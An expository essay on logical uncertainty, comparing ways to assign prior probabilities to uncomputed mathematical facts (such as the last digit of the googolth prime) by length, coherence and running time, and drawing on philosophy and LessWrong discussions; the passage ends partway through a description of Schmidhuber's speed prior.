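# Logical priors: how to weight short and long hypotheses about mathematical facts not yet computed

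## Uncertainty about facts that could be computed

A logical prior assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before someone has worked out which of them are true. For example, it could assign a probability to each possible last digit of the googolth prime. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and the usual estimate for the size of the n-th prime puts this one near 2.35 × 10¹⁰², so it has 103 digits. A program of a few lines could find it by listing the primes in order and stopping at the right one, but no computer could finish running that program in a practical amount of time.

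Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because a number with any other last digit is divisible by 2 or 5. An agent that knows only this about the last digit of a particular prime above 5 has no reason to favor any of the four, so it gives each probability 1/4. Yet one of the four answers is certain and the other three are impossible, in the same sense that 2 + 2 = 5 is impossible.

The last digit of the googolth prime is a logical fact, meaning that computation or proof can settle it without an experiment. An agent's uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty, which comes from not having done the computation. *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the general case as a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Reasoners with limited time and memory are called bounded agents, and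 all real reasoners are bounded.

The agent can use the probability 1/4 to value a bet. If someone offers a dollar for naming the last digit, the guess "7" is worth 25 cents to the agent and the guess "2" is worth nothing. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a robot that has ten seconds to make the same bet about the trillionth prime, with a cookie as the prize. The robot starts out knowing even less than the agent above. It treats "ends in 0", "ends in 1" and so on as ten unrelated strings of symbols, each as likely to be true as false, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable ways of marking the ten statements true or false. Proving that at least one statement is true rules out a single case and leaves 1,023. Proving that no two are true together leaves ten cases, so each digit has probability 1/10. Divisibility by 2 and by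 5 then rules out six digits, and the remaining four have probability 1/4 each.

Mathematicians often assign probabilities to facts they have not computed. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives 1/10 to each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, although nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed. For a large number N that no one has tested for divisors, he suggests 1/ln N as a reasonable probability that it is prime, which is about 1 in 235 for a number near 10¹⁰².

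### Why coherence rules out 1/4

Standard probability theory does not permit any of these numbers. Explaining why requires a language for writing mathematical statements. Logicians use first-order sentences, which are strings of symbols such as these: zero, "the next number after", plus, times, equals, "and", "or", "not", "for every number x", "there is a number x such that". The statement that no whole number squared gives 2 becomes ¬∃x(x·x=SS0), where S means "the next number after", so SS0 is 2. Sixteen symbols, including one that marks the end of a sentence, are enough for all of arithmetic, so each symbol can be written with four binary digits, or bits. The example has twelve symbols and an end mark, so it is 52 bits long.

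Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It has rules for "next number", addition and multiplication, as well as induction, the principle that whatever is true of 0, and passes from each number to the next, is true of every number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it printed, because the record of the run is a finite list of small calculations that can be rewritten as a proof. So if the googolth prime ends in 7, Peano arithmetic proves it, though a proof of this kind would have more than a googol lines.

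Coherence is the requirement that probabilities obey logic. Yuan states it as three rules:

- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Suppose the agent is certain of the axioms. Let T be the sentence "the googolth prime ends in 7", and let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in its proof. Then P(A) = 1, and by the third rule P(A) = P(A and T) + P(A and not T). Since A implies T, "A and not T" is a contradiction and has probability 0. Hence P(A and T) = 1, and P(T), which cannot be smaller, is also 1, however long the proof is. The other three digits get 0. The axioms for sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lead to this result more directly, because they give every logical truth probability 1.

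The same result can be stated in terms of models. A model of Peano arithmetic is any structure in which the axioms hold, and there are many besides the ordinary whole numbers. By a theorem that Yuan tentatively credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over models, where the probability of a sentence is the chance that it holds in a model drawn at random. Sentences that the axioms leave open, such as the one expressing that Peano arithmetic is consistent, hold in some models and fail in others, but what a halting program prints is the same in every model. A coherent agent may therefore be unsure about questions the axioms can't settle but has to be sure about the googolth prime, which seems backwards for a reasoner with limited time.

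Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner cannot learn by calculation, because every theorem already has probability 1 and conditioning on it changes nothing.

### Simplicity in empirical induction

A well-known prior for ordinary uncertainty, the kind that observations reduce, favors simplicity. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, with no limit on how long the program runs. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. The digits of π look random, but their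 complexity is tiny because a short program prints as many of them as one likes. Switching programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, since it would have to determine which short programs eventually print the string and which run forever.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, defined a prior based on the length of programs. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.) The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that sequence. Suppose an agent has seen 0101010101 and considers only two programs that fit, a 20-bit program that alternates forever and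 a 30-bit program that alternates for ten digits and then prints only 1s. The first has 2¹⁰, or 1024, times the weight of the second, so the agent gives probability 1024/1025 to a 0 as the next digit.

A good argument for this scheme, which doesn't depend on a preference for simplicity, is that the agent makes few mistakes when a short program generates the sequence. If a 20-bit program generates it, the probability the agent assigns to the data never falls below 2⁻²⁰, however long the sequence grows. That probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to each correct digit in turn. Each time the agent gives the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times.

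Weighting by length works badly when it is carried over in the obvious way from programs to mathematical sentences. Solomonoff's agent is logically omniscient. It knows what every program prints, so it never has to guess at the googolth prime. A bounded agent does have to guess, and it needs weights on something other than programs. Let µ be the length weight of a sentence, 2 to the minus its length in bits, and compare the four sentences "the googolth prime ends in d", with d equal to 1, 3, 7 or 9. In the notation above, 1 is S0 and 9 is SSSSSSSSS0. If the digit occurs once in the sentence, the four lengths differ only by the extra S's, which add 0, 8, 24 and 32 bits. Scaled to add up to 1, the length weights put about 0.996 on the digit 1. That figure comes entirely from the notation, in which smaller numbers are shorter to write, and not from any fact about primes. With a separate symbol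 for each decimal digit, the four sentences have equal length and each gets a weight of 1/4.

One could instead attach the weights to whole theories, to programs that predict the truth values of sentences, or to proofs. The argument about the 20-bit program might have a counterpart for some of these, even if it has none for single sentences.

### What philosophers have given up to make room

Any prior over logical facts must be able to give them probabilities between 0 and 1, and philosophers and statisticians have disagreed for decades about how to allow this. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the British statistician I. J. Good accepted that a person's probability for a mathematical theorem may change through thought alone, which gives up the idea that the evidence by itself fixes a probability.

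Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in 1967. He pointed out that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for this cost, and suspected that doing so would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) presents the problem as a betting game. A bookie announces prices for bets, a gambler chooses which side of each to take, and the prices are incoherent if the gambler can secure a profit in every possible state of the world. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every state, so a bookie who charges ten cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if the sixth digit is 2 is certain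 to lose 90 cents to a gambler who buys it.

One can keep the theory and treat omniscience as a standard for ideal reasoners. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild discusses a defence of this kind by Jennifer Carr, who argues that theories for limited reasoners have no privileged way to choose which limitations excuse a failure. He objects that everyone fails the ideal standard alike, careful planners as well as people who consult horoscopes. He proposes to hold reasoners only to norms that some computer program could satisfy. This relaxes the standard but does not help with the googolth prime, because he sets aside limits on time and memory, and a program without those limits can compute the digit.

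Others have tried to weaken the theory. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, an essay first published in 1967, begins from Savage's digit of π. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, draws from it an idea about what "in every possible state" means in the betting argument. That argument needs a list of possible worlds, which usually contains only the logically possible ones. Hacking replaces these with personally possible worlds, roughly those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For the agent with the googolth prime there are four, one for each possible digit. If the agent pays 30 cents for each of four one-dollar tickets, it spends $1.20 and gets back $1 in all four worlds, which is irrational by its own standards. At 25 cents each it breaks even, and no gambler can profit from it in all four worlds.

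An argument from accuracy gives the same result. The score of a set of probabilities is the sum of its squared distances from the truth, so lower is better. Assigning 1/4 to each digit scores 0.75 whichever digit is right. Certainty that the digit is 7 scores 0 if 7 is right and 2 if it is not. The same digit occurs in every world on the usual list, so certainty about that digit always scores better than assigning 1/4 to each. On the agent's own list, that certainty scores better in one world and worse in three.

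Hacking gives up an external standard. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that he lets the agent determine the space of possibilities, and they ask what then remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. The question is fair, because an agent that never thinks never rules anything out. Pettigrew replies by using Good's theorem on the value of information to say when a person deserves criticism for failing to reason further. In the one-dollar bet on the googolth prime, knowing the digit raises the value of the bet from 25 cents to a dollar, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than 75 cents. It costs Savage's bettor more than that, so he may leave the digit uncomputed. For an agent that computes at no cost, the computation is always worth doing, which is how Pettigrew recovers omniscience as a requirement on ideal agents.

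Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) seeks to explain how a theory can gain support from a fact that everyone already knew. If the evidence E already has probability 1, conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of the theory H. Garber's answer is that scientists learn that H entails E, so he adds sentences of the form "H entails E" to the language and lets them have probabilities of their own. The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical parallel in a comment under Yuan's post. Someone is 50 percent sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and then learns that at height zero the formula gives the area of a flat ring, which they already knew. If the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1, their confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent.

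To make room for this, Garber ignores most of the structure of mathematics. His agent sees how sentences combine through "and", "or" and "not", but not the numbers and functions inside them, so it treats "the googolth prime ends in 7" as a single letter. The agent must still recognise every tautology built from such letters, and with 100 different letters a truth table has about 10³⁰ rows. Pettigrew's example of blameless ignorance is a first-year student halfway through a truth table of four rows, and that student still counts as irrational under Garber's theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that the approach cannot solve the original puzzle, and that the classical theory has a straightforward solution.

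Gaifman's 2004 proposal restricts which deductions count, so two logically equivalent sentences need not have the same probability. It therefore gives up the second of the coherence rules above, at least in full strength. Seidenfeld and colleagues object to both Garber's and Gaifman's proposals on the grounds that an actual person's reasoning need not match any proposed restricted set of inference rules, and that neither proposal explains how the agent should act on its probabilities.

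The LessWrong post with the robot describes a similar approach, which does answer the second objection. The robot deduces what it can in the time available, spreads probability as evenly as its theorems permit, and picks the guess with the highest expected number of cookies. But spreading probability evenly has an odd side effect, which a smaller example in the post shows. Exactly one of three statements, A, B and C, is true, and the robot starts with P(A) = 1/2. It then proves four theorems in turn: at least one of the three is true (P(A) becomes 4/7), A and B are not both true (2/5), A and C are not both true (1/4), and B and C are not both true (1/3). If A is the true statement, the second and third theorems lowered the robot's probability for it, even though both theorems are correct.

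Good later proposed another device, the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who withholds information on instruction. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply it to the sixth decimal digit of π. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area. The Stooge draws 10¹⁶ random points in the circle and reports how many fall in a certain region, without revealing that the region is this square. The statistician can be coherently uncertain about the region's share of the area, because to her it is an ordinary unknown quantity. From the report, she concludes that the share lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 with probability above 0.999. The Stooge, who knows that the share equals 2/π, can then tell her that the sixth decimal digit is 2 with at least that probability. This procedure violates the principle of total evidence, by which one should use everything one knows. Seidenfeld and colleagues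 also doubt that the statistician could specify a suitable substitute quantity without using the knowledge she is supposed to lack.

Their own proposal keeps the usual list of possible worlds, admits that the bounded agent is incoherent, and measures by how much. The measure is the gambler's guaranteed profit divided by a normalising sum, which in the simplest version is the size of the stake. For a single price on a quantity with a fixed value, the rate of incoherence is then just the distance between the two. A price of 0.25 on the true last digit of the googolth prime has a rate of 0.75, and the same price on a false one has a rate of 0.25. They also prove that an incoherent agent has good reason to go on using Bayes' rule. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that starts with incoherent probabilities for 2/π and updates on the random points converges on the right value, and its rate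 of incoherence shrinks to zero. This gives up coherence as a requirement and keeps it as a direction of travel. It depends, though, on a supply of data whose distribution reflects the unknown number, and it is hard to see what would play the part of the random points for the last digit of one particular prime. (Logical induction, a more recent proposal, also tolerates incoherence, and asks only that no efficiently computable gambler can win without limit while risking a limited amount.)

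Allowing uncertainty about a computable fact does not determine which prior to use. Hacking's condition is that the probabilities of the four digits add up to 1. The even split meets this condition, but so does the assignment that gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.996 because of how numerals are written in Peano arithmetic.

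## What it can mean to favour simple mathematical statements

A logical prior cannot always give shorter statements a higher probability of being true, because every statement A has a negation, "not A", of almost the same length. Manfred (2014) raises this as a difficulty for extending Occam's razor to mathematics in a LessWrong post, *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability*. The probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1, so an agent that gives a long statement 0.01 has to give its negation 0.99.

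In the sixteen-symbol notation, a negation sign adds 4 bits. Suppose an agent divides its probability between a statement A and its negation in proportion to their length weights. Then A gets 16 times the share of "not A", for a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. But "not not A" is another 4 bits longer than "not A", so by the same rule "not A" also gets 0.94. The probabilities of A and "not A" then add up to 1.88, when they should add up to 1. An agent with no information that favours either A or "not A" should give each a probability of 1/2, whatever their lengths.

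Length also ignores how a sentence is put together. A LessWrong user who writes as cousin_it replied to Manfred that a conjunction of many parts should have a low probability and a disjunction of many parts a high one. This follows from a rule in Demski (2012), *Logical Prior Probability*, which is that if A implies B, then P(A) can't be greater than P(B). "A and B" implies A, and A implies "A or B". Take ten widely separated primes, all too large to compute, and treat their last digits as independent. Each ends in 7 with probability 1/4. The statement that all ten end in 7 has probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million, while the statement that at least one of them does has probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, about 0.94. Written out in full, the two sentences have exactly the same length, because they differ only in having "and" or "or" in nine places. (cousin_it would rather weight proofs by length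 than statements, partly because disjunctions tend to have shorter proofs.)

### When exactly one statement on a list is true

An agent can consistently favour short statements if it knows that exactly one statement on a list is true. Such a list is called an exclusive set. For example, the googolth prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the four statements that each give one of these as its last digit form an exclusive set.

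Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, faced the same issue with scientific laws. He wanted to give simpler laws a higher prior probability, so that a straight line would start out more probable than a parabola. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that a straight line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero. "The points lie on a line" therefore implies "the points lie on a parabola" and can't be more probable. The objection disappears if the parabola's squared term must have a nonzero coefficient, because then the two hypotheses exclude each other.

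Manfred asks what an agent should believe if a trusted source says that some extremely complicated sum equals A, B or C, three expressions of differing complexity. Suppose they are 10, 12 and 20 bits long. Three possible rules give the following probabilities:

| Answer | Equal weights | 2 to the minus length | Inverse square of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 bits | 0.333 | 0.799 | 0.51 |
| B, 12 bits | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.36 |
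| C, 20 bits | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

The middle column comes from the ratios 1024 : 256 : 1, and the last from 1/100, 1/144 and 1/400. Each of the three columns adds up to 1 and obeys the rules of probability. Manfred worries that an agent using either of the unequal columns may be making up information, since it learned nothing from the source about which answer is more likely.

The penalty for being wrong differs a great deal between the columns. A common penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to the true answer, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 and 1/4 gives 2. With equal weights, the penalty is 1.58 whichever answer is true. With length weights, it is 0.32 if A is true, 2.32 if B is true and 10.32 if C is true. Even if B is never true, an agent facing many such questions does worse with length weights than with equal weights once C is true more than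 about one time in eight. Whether that happens depends on where the questions come from. In one of the variations Manfred suggests, the agent knows that the sum is about as complicated as C, and it is then hard to see why C should be a thousand times less likely than A.

The agent also needs a way to measure complexity. It can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, and the only measure it is sure to have is the length of the sentence as written. Manfred uses a compromise, apparent complexity, which is the length of the shortest description an agent finds after a brief search. A numeral of a thousand nines takes 4,000 bits at 4 bits a digit, but even a brief search should find a short program that prints it.

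This does not remove the dependence on language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that any theory can be written as a single letter in a suitably contrived language. Adding a 4-bit symbol for C to the language above raises C's probability under the length weights from 0.001 to 0.98. Schwarz concludes that either the rational prior is relative to a language or one language is privileged. He prefers the second view but doesn't know how to define the privileged language.

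### Why infinite lists are different

Infinitely many mutually exclusive candidates cannot all have equal probability, because their total would be infinite if each probability were positive and zero if each were zero. Only finitely many sentences have any given length, so the set must include arbitrarily long candidates. At most 1,000 candidates can have a probability of 0.001 or more, so every candidate beyond some length must fall below 0.001. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

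How fast the probabilities must fall depends on how many candidates each length has. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, strings of 20 bits. If all of them are candidates, their average probability is at most about one in a million, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Setting each probability to the inverse square of the string's length would make it 1/400, for a total of more than 2,600. Richard Kennaway makes this argument in a reply to Manfred, saying that complicated hypotheses must on average be at least exponentially less likely because there are exponentially many of them. He adds that one could even say Solomonoff's probabilities fall as slowly as possible.

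The Kraft inequality makes this more precise. If no codeword in a set of binary codewords is the beginning of another, their length weights add up to at most 1. The weight of a codeword of ℓ bits, 2 to the minus ℓ, is the chance that an endless series of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, begins with that codeword. The series can't begin with two different codewords from the set, so these chances add up to at most 1. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

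The inequality has a converse, which weakens the case for simplicity. For any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1, there is a set of codewords with those lengths. So an agent can start from any probabilities and construct a code in which a candidate with probability p has a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. Each probability is then within a factor of two of the candidate's length weight in that code. Every prior over an infinite set of mutually exclusive candidates therefore favours short candidates in some language, even if it was chosen without regard to simplicity.

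Manfred asks why a simplicity prior should be exponential in length rather than follow a power law. Which of these shapes a prior has also depends on the language. Suppose the agent is unsure which whole number above zero answers a question, and gives each number n a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to 1. In Peano arithmetic, n is written as a zero with n S's in front of it, so its length is n + 1 and the probability falls roughly as the inverse square of length. In binary, n takes about log₂ n digits, and the same probabilities fall roughly as 2^(−2L), where L is the number of digits.

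None of this applies to a finite list. Manfred replies to Kennaway that infinitely many programs fit any data, but the sum has only three options, and giving them probabilities that follow a power law does no harm. Equal weights do no harm either. However, an agent may not have started with three options. If it began with length weights over an infinite list and then learned that the answer was A, B or C, conditioning would preserve the ratios 1024 : 256 : 1 and give probabilities of 0.799, 0.200 and 0.001. An agent thinking about the last digit of the googolth prime has a short list from the beginning.

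### Weights that do not measure likelihood

In another reply to Manfred, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote that he knew of no proposed prior that made simple sentences more likely to be true. He thought Manfred had misunderstood what the weights were for, and gave three other interpretations, one for each of the proposals then under discussion.

*Maximize worst case bayes score* sets out Garrabrant's own proposal, in which the weights determine how much each error matters. The agent gives every statement φ a probability P(φ). It scores µ(φ) × log₂ P(φ) if φ is true and µ(φ) × log₂(1 − P(φ)) if φ is false, where µ is the length weight, scaled so that the weights of all statements add up to 1. The total is never above zero. An adversary then picks the model of the axioms that gives the agent the lowest total, and this model settles every statement the axioms leave open. Giving 1/2 to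 every statement scores exactly −1 in every model. Garrabrant proves that exactly one assignment has the best worst-case score and that it is coherent. Like any coherent assignment that accepts the axioms, it therefore gives probability 1 to the correct last digit of the googolth prime. It gives intermediate probabilities only to statements the axioms don't settle.

A, B and C illustrate the effect of the weights if one treats all three as open and counts only errors on these three statements. The best assignment makes the score the same whichever answer is true, which happens when µ × log₂(p/(1 − p)) is the same for all three. The resulting probabilities are about 0.499 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.006 for C. An error about C counts for so little that the agent can give C a low probability and split the rest almost evenly between A and B, even though A has four times the weight of B.

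Paul Christiano's prior, from the 2014 report that MIRI announced, starts from length weights and adjusts them for consistency. Garrabrant describes it as giving more priority to keeping simple sentences near 1/2. Manfred thinks it is instead meant to make probabilities proportional to the length weights, which would bring A, B and C back to 0.799, 0.200 and 0.001. In an earlier post, *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, he had pointed out that even then long statements don't become exponentially unlikely in general. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must still add up to 1, so in a state of ignorance every statement gets 1/2, and the weights matter only when there are more than two options and they differ in length.

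Abram Demski's prior builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, short ones more often, and rejecting any that contradict those already drawn. Garrabrant interprets this as meaning that the truth of a simple sentence is more likely to affect the truth of a complicated one than the other way round. He has in mind a version that is equally likely to draw a sentence or its negation. With only A, B, C and their negations to draw from, this version gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.30 and C 0.25. C's probability is this high because "not A" is drawn as often as A, and "not A" leaves B and C equally likely, since settling either one also settles the other.

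The probabilities of the three candidates therefore depend heavily on how the weights are used, and the longest candidate's ranges from 0.001 to 0.25. Garrabrant's reply is right about the versions he describes, but it applies to fewer versions than it seems to. If the draw is only from A, B and C, without their negations, the first one drawn wins, as *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* notes, and the length weights become the probabilities. Demski also says explicitly that shorter theories are more likely to occur in his random sequence. Manfred could also point to less careful proposals that apply Solomonoff's scheme directly to sentences. In his earlier post, he grants that this kind of weighting is essential for guarantees about learning, but he also asks what information an agent has that longer sentences really are less likely.

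Garrabrant also explains why the weights can look like a preference for simple truths. If exactly one of seven statements is true, their average probability is 1/7. A prior that keeps the shortest statement near 1/2 puts it well above that average and leaves the other six with an average of about 1/12. If the agent instead knows that exactly five of the seven are true, the average is 5/7, or about 0.71. Keeping the shortest statement at 1/2 then means the other six must average 0.75, so the shortest gets a lower probability than the average of the rest.

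Manfred replies that one can always turn such knowledge into an exclusive set. There are 21 ways to choose which five of the seven are true, and exactly one of them is correct. That works, but which statements the length weights favor then depends on how one writes the 21 possibilities. If one writes out all seven statements each time, joined by "and", with a negation sign before the two false ones, all 21 sentences have the same length and each gets probability 1/21. Each statement is true in 15 of the 21, so its probability is 5/7 whatever its length. If one writes only the five true statements, the shortest sentence is the one without the two longest statements, and short statements again get higher probability. Writing only the two false statements has the opposite effect, because the shortest sentence is then the one in which the two shortest statements are false.

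### Long expressions that equal 42

An expression's length might still be evidence of whether it equals a particular number when its writer is aiming for that number. Manfred imagines trying to write an expression equal to a number the reader knows, and telling the reader only how complex the expression is. An expression that is too simple can't equal a complicated number. Once the expression is complex enough, he suggests, the number of possible wrong answers grows with its complexity, so it should be less likely to equal the intended number. He asks whether this probability declines exponentially in the limit.

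Suppose the number is 42 and the random expression is made of digits, plus signs, times signs and brackets. No expression with one symbol equals 42. With two symbols, the only expressions are the 90 numerals from 10 to 99, so the chance is 1 in 90. With three symbols, there are 900 numerals, 100 sums of two digits, 100 products of two digits and 10 digits in brackets. Only 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 equal 42, so the chance is 2 in 1,110, or 1 in 555.

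The chance levels off above zero, cousin_it argues, even though this looks like the start of a steep decline. For any expression E, 42 + 0 × (E) equals 42 and is only seven symbols longer than E. There are fourteen symbols to choose from, so each extra symbol multiplies the number of expressions by at most about 14, and seven extra symbols multiply it by at most about 14⁷, or 105 million. Therefore, at least one in roughly 105 million long expressions has this form, however long they are.

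The simplicity that matters here is that of the number. The same trick for a ten-digit number adds fifteen symbols instead of seven, so the share it guarantees is about 1.5 billion times smaller.

Manfred objected that his question was about apparent complexity rather than length, and that 42 + 0 × (E) appears no more complex than 42. Another LessWrong user, lackofcheese, answered that he was confusing the complexity of a sentence with the complexity of its value. To print 0 × (E), an agent has to print E, and a random E has no short description. Manfred accepted the correction.

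Koechlin, Nicaud and Rotondo (2019) prove a related and more general result in *Uniform Random Expressions Lack Expressivity*. They consider expressions that contain an absorbing part, meaning one that an operation returns whatever it is combined with, as multiplying anything by 0 gives 0. They choose an expression of size n uniformly at random and simplify it by repeatedly replacing such combinations with the absorbing part. The average size of the result stays below a fixed bound however large n becomes. For regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text, over a two-letter alphabet, Rotondo (2025) gives a limiting average of 3,624,217 in *Semantic reductions in random expression trees*. Additional simplification rules reduce it to about 78. *The relation between tree size complexity and probability for Boolean functions* (2014) uses a similar idea for random formulas of "and" and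 "or", and obtains large formulas for a function by expanding one of the smallest formulas that compute it.

These results depend on how one picks the random expression. Rotondo also analyses another method, which software testers often use. It picks an operation with fixed probabilities, splits the remaining symbols between the two sides, with every split equally likely, and repeats this on each side. He finds five regimes for this method. In his experiments with regular expressions, the simplified expressions grew to millions of symbols when the method picked all three operations equally often. When it picked the absorbing operation 80% of the time, they stayed in the thousands, even for expressions that started with a billion symbols.

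The method also undermines cousin_it's count. Suppose 42 and 0 are single symbols and brackets add no length. To produce 42 + 0 × (E) with n symbols in total, the method has to put exactly one symbol to the left of the plus sign, which has a chance of 1 in n − 2, and then exactly one to the left of the times sign, which has a chance of 1 in n − 4. The chance of both splits is about one in a million at a thousand symbols and about one in a trillion at a million symbols. Expressions of this form therefore no longer keep the chance of 42 above zero as n grows, though expressions of other forms might.

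## Short programs that take too long to run

Sometimes the simplest description of a mathematical answer is a program that takes too long for anyone to run. The LessWrong users who discussed A, B and C also considered digits of π that are far beyond those anyone has computed. One example is the 100 digits after position 10¹⁰⁰. A program of a few lines prints them by computing π from the start and discarding the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. Nearly every other string of 100 digits has a complexity of about 332 bits, because there are 10¹⁰⁰ such strings and 10¹⁰⁰ is about 2³³². The right answer is therefore much simpler than almost all the other candidates, but an agent can't tell which string it is without running the program.

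Giving most of the weight to the right program doesn't remove the need to run it. Suppose an agent has compared several programs with the known digits of π, and now gives 0.999 of its weight to the program that computes π and 0.001 to one that picks digits at random. Its probability that the block starts with a 7 is 0.9991 if the first program prints a 7 there, and 0.0001 otherwise. To find out which, the agent has to compute the same 10¹⁰⁰ digits it was trying to avoid computing.

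The same problem affects mathematical statements in general. cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, proposed numbering all the sentences of arithmetic and treating their truth values as one long string of bits. A proof search would supply some of the bits, and Solomonoff's prior would predict the rest. The programmer Wei Dai replied that a short program could search all proofs up to a length of, say, 10¹⁰⁰. It would then print 1 for each sentence it had proved, 0 for each it had disproved, and a coin flip for the others. This program fits every bit that a real proof search will ever supply, and it's hard to think of a comparably short program that fits them as well without being a variation on it. Almost all the weight would end up on programs of this kind, which the agent can't use. cousin_it agreed that mostly slow programs would probably win,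 and suggested trying a prior that rewards fast ones. (He retracted the post for a different reason, which was that he had assumed without proof that the prior learns every computable regularity.)

An agent could instead give each program a time limit and ignore those that exceed it. Some limit is unavoidable because some programs never halt, as *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, another LessWrong post, points out. But a time limit alone leaves few useful programs. Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running such a search on the largest supercomputer with 50 years of stock prices as data. The search runs out of time without finding a useful program, because useful programs that reproduce all the prices exactly are extremely rare.

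His remedy is to accept programs that make errors and add the length of the corrections to the length of the program. If N bits of data are divided into chunks of L bits, and a program gets a fraction P of the bits wrong, listing the errors in each chunk takes at most about (N/L) × log₂(PL) + NP × log₂ L bits. With 10,000 bits of data, chunks of 100 bits and an error rate of 5 percent, that is 232 + 3,322, or about 3,550 bits. A program shorter than about 6,450 bits, together with its corrections, is then still shorter than a direct listing of the data. For the remote digits of π, the obvious fast program treats all ten digits as equally likely, but it saves nothing over a direct listing.

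### Why all zeros looks attractive

The agent could also use apparent complexity, which counts only the descriptions the agent can find in a brief search. This excludes the π program, because the agent can't check what string that program describes. However, the weighting then favors strings that are simple for reasons unrelated to π.

Suppose for illustration that the shortest program for 100 zeros has 40 bits, and that a program that prints a string by listing its digits has 20 bits plus 332 for the digits. All 10¹⁰⁰ listing programs together have a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, and the program for zeros has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. The agent gives the all-zeros string a probability of about one in a million, compared with one in 10¹⁰⁰ if it treated all strings equally. It would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the block is all zeros, even though nothing it knows about π supports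 that price.

One argument for favoring simple strings is legitimate, but it is much weaker. A program can print the m digits of π after position n if it contains n, m and a fixed routine for computing π, so the complexity of the block is at most about log₂ n + log₂ m bits plus a constant. For a million digits starting anywhere before position 10¹⁰⁰, this bound is about 352 bits plus the constant, whereas most strings of a million digits need more than three million bits. Most such strings therefore cannot occur there, but the argument does not rule out the all-zeros string.

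Suppose the agent uses this bound and spreads its probability evenly over all strings of a million digits that have programs of at most 500 bits. There are at most about 10¹⁵¹ such strings, so the string of all zeros gets a probability of at least about 10⁻¹⁵¹. This is far higher than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still far below one in a million. For blocks of 100 digits, the bound excludes nothing, because a program of a little over 332 bits can list any such block.

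### Penalties on running time

Leonid Levin, a Soviet-born computer scientist, proposed a measure of complexity that counts time as well as length. The cost of a program is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes to print the string. The Kt complexity of the string is the lowest cost of any program that prints it:

Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p of |p| + log₂ t(p, x)

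Here |p| is the length of the program and t(p, x) is its running time. Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as lengthening the program by one bit. The total is 40 for both a 20-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and a 30-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and used a similar idea to change it. His prior is based on an algorithm called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A 3-bit program that needs four steps first finishes in phase 5, when it gets 2² steps. Each time a program prints x in phase i, it adds 2⁻ⁱ × 2^(−|p|) to the prior probability of x. The 3-bit program adds 1/256 in phase 5 and another 1/256 in all later phases combined.

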